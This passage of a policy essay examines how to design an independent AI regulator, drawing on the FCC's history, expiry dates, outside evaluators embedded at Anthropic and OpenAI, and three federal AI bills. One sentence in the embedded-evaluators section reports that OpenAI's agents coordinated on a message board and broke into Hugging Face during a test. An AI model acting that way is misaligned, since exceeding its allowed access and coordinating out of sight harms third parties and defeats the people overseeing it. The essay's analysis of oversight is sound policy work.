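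Congress could instead create a separate body that only tests models and publishes the results. The Court left open whether officials who exercise no executive power can be protected from removal, so this body might be able to stay independent. Its case for protection would be weaker if it could force companies to give it access. Congress should also specify what happens to an agency's powers if a court strikes down its members' protection. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* says the Court did not decide that question.

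### Jamison's argument and expiry dates

*A President Unbound*, a law review essay on the *Slaughter* ruling, quotes a warning about agencies becoming "mere political instruments". Jamison, who studies regulation at the University of Florida, thinks this had already happened to the FCC. Congress created the agency to supervise telephone monopolies and a small number of broadcasters, but those monopolies are gone and viewers can now choose among countless streaming programmes. He thinks the lack of a clear mission makes the FCC a "convenient political tool", so Congress should close it and give its useful functions to other agencies.

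He cites a study of the FCC's votes from 1994 to 2016, which found that commissioners split along party lines in 26 percent of votes under Wheeler, compared with 8 percent under other Democratic chairs and 4 percent under Republican ones. These figures fit his argument, but commissioners can also vote with their party because they agree with it.

Earlier history is a bigger problem for Jamison, because it shows that a clear purpose did not keep politics out of regulation. The Federal Radio Commission took Robert Shuler off the air when frequencies were scarce, and Nixon talked about the *Washington Post*'s licences when there were only three big television networks. Jamison would also move some functions to agencies that answer directly to the president, though he admits that protecting them from political interference needs more work.

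His argument is still a good reason to make Congress review an AI regulator regularly. Expiry dates can force such a review. They can also help the public. WLBT's viewers got the chance to challenge the station only because its licence ran out. But expiry dates also give officials leverage, as ABC found. Congress gives the FCC only temporary authority to auction frequencies, which lapsed from March 2023 to July 2025 because Congress did not renew it in time.

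A similar lapse in AI safety law could be dangerous. It would be safer to put an expiry date on technical thresholds, which go out of date quickly. At the rate of improvement Ball estimated, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today will take 4 × 10²⁴ in two years, and a threshold of 10²⁵ would no longer cover it. The law could require the regulator to set a new threshold every two years, and keep the old one in force until it does.

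### Evaluators inside the companies

A licence lets the government stop a model, but the government sees mainly what the developer shows it. An inspector inside the company can see much more, including work on models that the public never uses, but may have no power to stop anything. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators in.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | Mid-November 2026 |
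| Evaluators | Six staff of METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each evaluator |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

METR's staff work at Anthropic by agreement. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, which is generous because a bank cannot remove its examiners. In that respect METR's staff are more like Admiral Bullard, who attended RCA's board meetings for the Navy at the directors' invitation.

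METR's report of 5 November shows the value and limits of this access. METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and it separately criticised the company's August risk report for understating the acceleration. Outsiders could hardly have established this. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, out of a legitimate worry that it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

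A government official with a duty of secrecy could read the full report and decide whether each redaction was justified. Congress could also limit how long a company may delay publication and bar it from expelling an evaluator for an unwelcome finding. These rules would reduce the evaluators' dependence on the companies, which is the main risk of capture.

If an evaluator inside OpenAI had noticed its agents' message board, the evaluator could have warned the company before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But somebody would still have needed the power to stop the test. A good system would therefore let an evaluator's warning trigger a quick government decision, with the court review described above.

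### How the federal proposals measure up

The main terms of the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts cover some of the eight safeguards much better than others.

| Safeguard | The federal proposals |
|---|---|
| Clear statutory authority | Strong, since all three would expressly let the government block dangerous models |
| Narrow written standards | Weak in the FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding safety standards; the SAFE AI Act provides for government standards |
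| Prompt court review | Most important for the MONITOR Act, under which a model must wait for approval |
| Public right to object | Not a main term, although the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for some harm to other people |
| Equal treatment | Not a main term |
| Separation | Not a main term |
| Independent commission | No, because the regulator would belong to the Commerce Department, whose head serves at the president's pleasure |
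| Expiry dates | Not a main term |

The MONITOR Act would give officials the most power to punish a company by not making a decision, so it most needs a deadline for decisions. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies whether or not the companies invited them. But the president could influence the evaluators through the Commerce Secretary, so letting them publish their findings without the Secretary's approval would help.

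State laws would be a backstop, since none of the three would override stronger state laws. If a president told the Commerce Department not to act against a favoured developer, as happened with TikTok, California could still enforce its own law against that developer.
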